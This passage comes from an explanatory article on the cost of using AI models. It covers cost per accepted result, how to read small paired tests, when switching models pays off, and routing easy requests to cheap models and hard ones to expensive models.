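The last step gives the cost per accepted result directly. If the reviewer rejects most of a model's work within seconds, the recorded minutes will reflect how short those checks were, whereas the simple rule assumes every check costs the same.

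The evidence about accuracy comes from the tasks that only one model got right, as in the paired comparison described earlier. If there are 20 of them, a split of 15 to 5 is unlikely to be chance, but 14 to 6 is inconclusive, as small tests often are. For example, Kaliaperumal tested one small model on 100 mathematics problems, using a single answer and then a vote among four. The single answer scored 58 and the vote scored 62, but equally good methods would differ by at least that much 48% of the time.

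A user can decide whether to switch models even when a test finds no clear difference between them. If the newer model costs five times as much and shows no clear benefit on 100 ordinary tasks, the user has little reason to pay for it on those tasks. If it costs less and makes no new kinds of serious error, a tie is enough to justify switching.

If the test takes $500 of staff time, a model that saves 30 cents per result would have to produce about 1,700 results to recover that cost before the next release replaces it. A model that saves $50 per result, as in the hard case above, would recover it after ten. A small firm with easy work can therefore reasonably ignore most releases and test once or twice a year, while a firm with hard work should keep its test set ready and rerun it on each major release.

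### Sending only the hard tasks to the expensive model

A customer can use different models for different requests. A program called a router estimates how hard each request is and sends it to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Vercel suggests three tiers, with models such as GPT-6 Luna for routine requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol for medium ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra for the hardest.

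The savings from routing depend on the mix of work. In the two invented cases from earlier, if 99 tasks in 100 are easy, the average cost per accepted result is $2.31 with the older model alone and $2.20 with the newer one alone. A perfect router, which sends only the hard task to the newer model, lowers the average to $1.81, 18% less than using the newer model throughout. The bill for the models alone falls by 58%, but most of the total is checking, which routing does not reduce. Companies that sell routers estimate that routing cuts spending on models by 40 to 70%. Vercel itself treats that range as an upper bound because the estimates come from sellers. A buyer should ask whether a promised saving refers to the model bill or to the total including checking.

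The router saves 39 cents when it sends an easy task to the older model, but sending a hard task there costs an extra $50, so one misrouted hard task cancels the savings on about 130 easy ones. If nobody checks the result, the user may never learn that a weaker model answered.

If a reliable check exists, the user doesn't have to guess which tasks need the expensive model. They can start every task on the cheap model and send only the failures to the expensive one. On the easy task, this works almost as well as perfect routing. On the hard task, it costs $70 instead of $60, because the first attempt usually fails and someone still has to check it. The gap widens if the tasks the cheap model fails are also harder than average for the expensive one.

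Users may need only two models. Kaliaperumal compared six models on 14 benchmarks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch and found that choosing the better of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for each benchmark gave the same result as choosing among all six. Picking the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only 5%, because when Sol scored highest, it usually led by a wide margin. Both calculations use scores known in advance, whereas a working router has to predict which model will do best. He also found no use for GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle tier, because for each of its effort settings, some setting of Luna or Sol was either more capable at no extra cost or equally capable for less.
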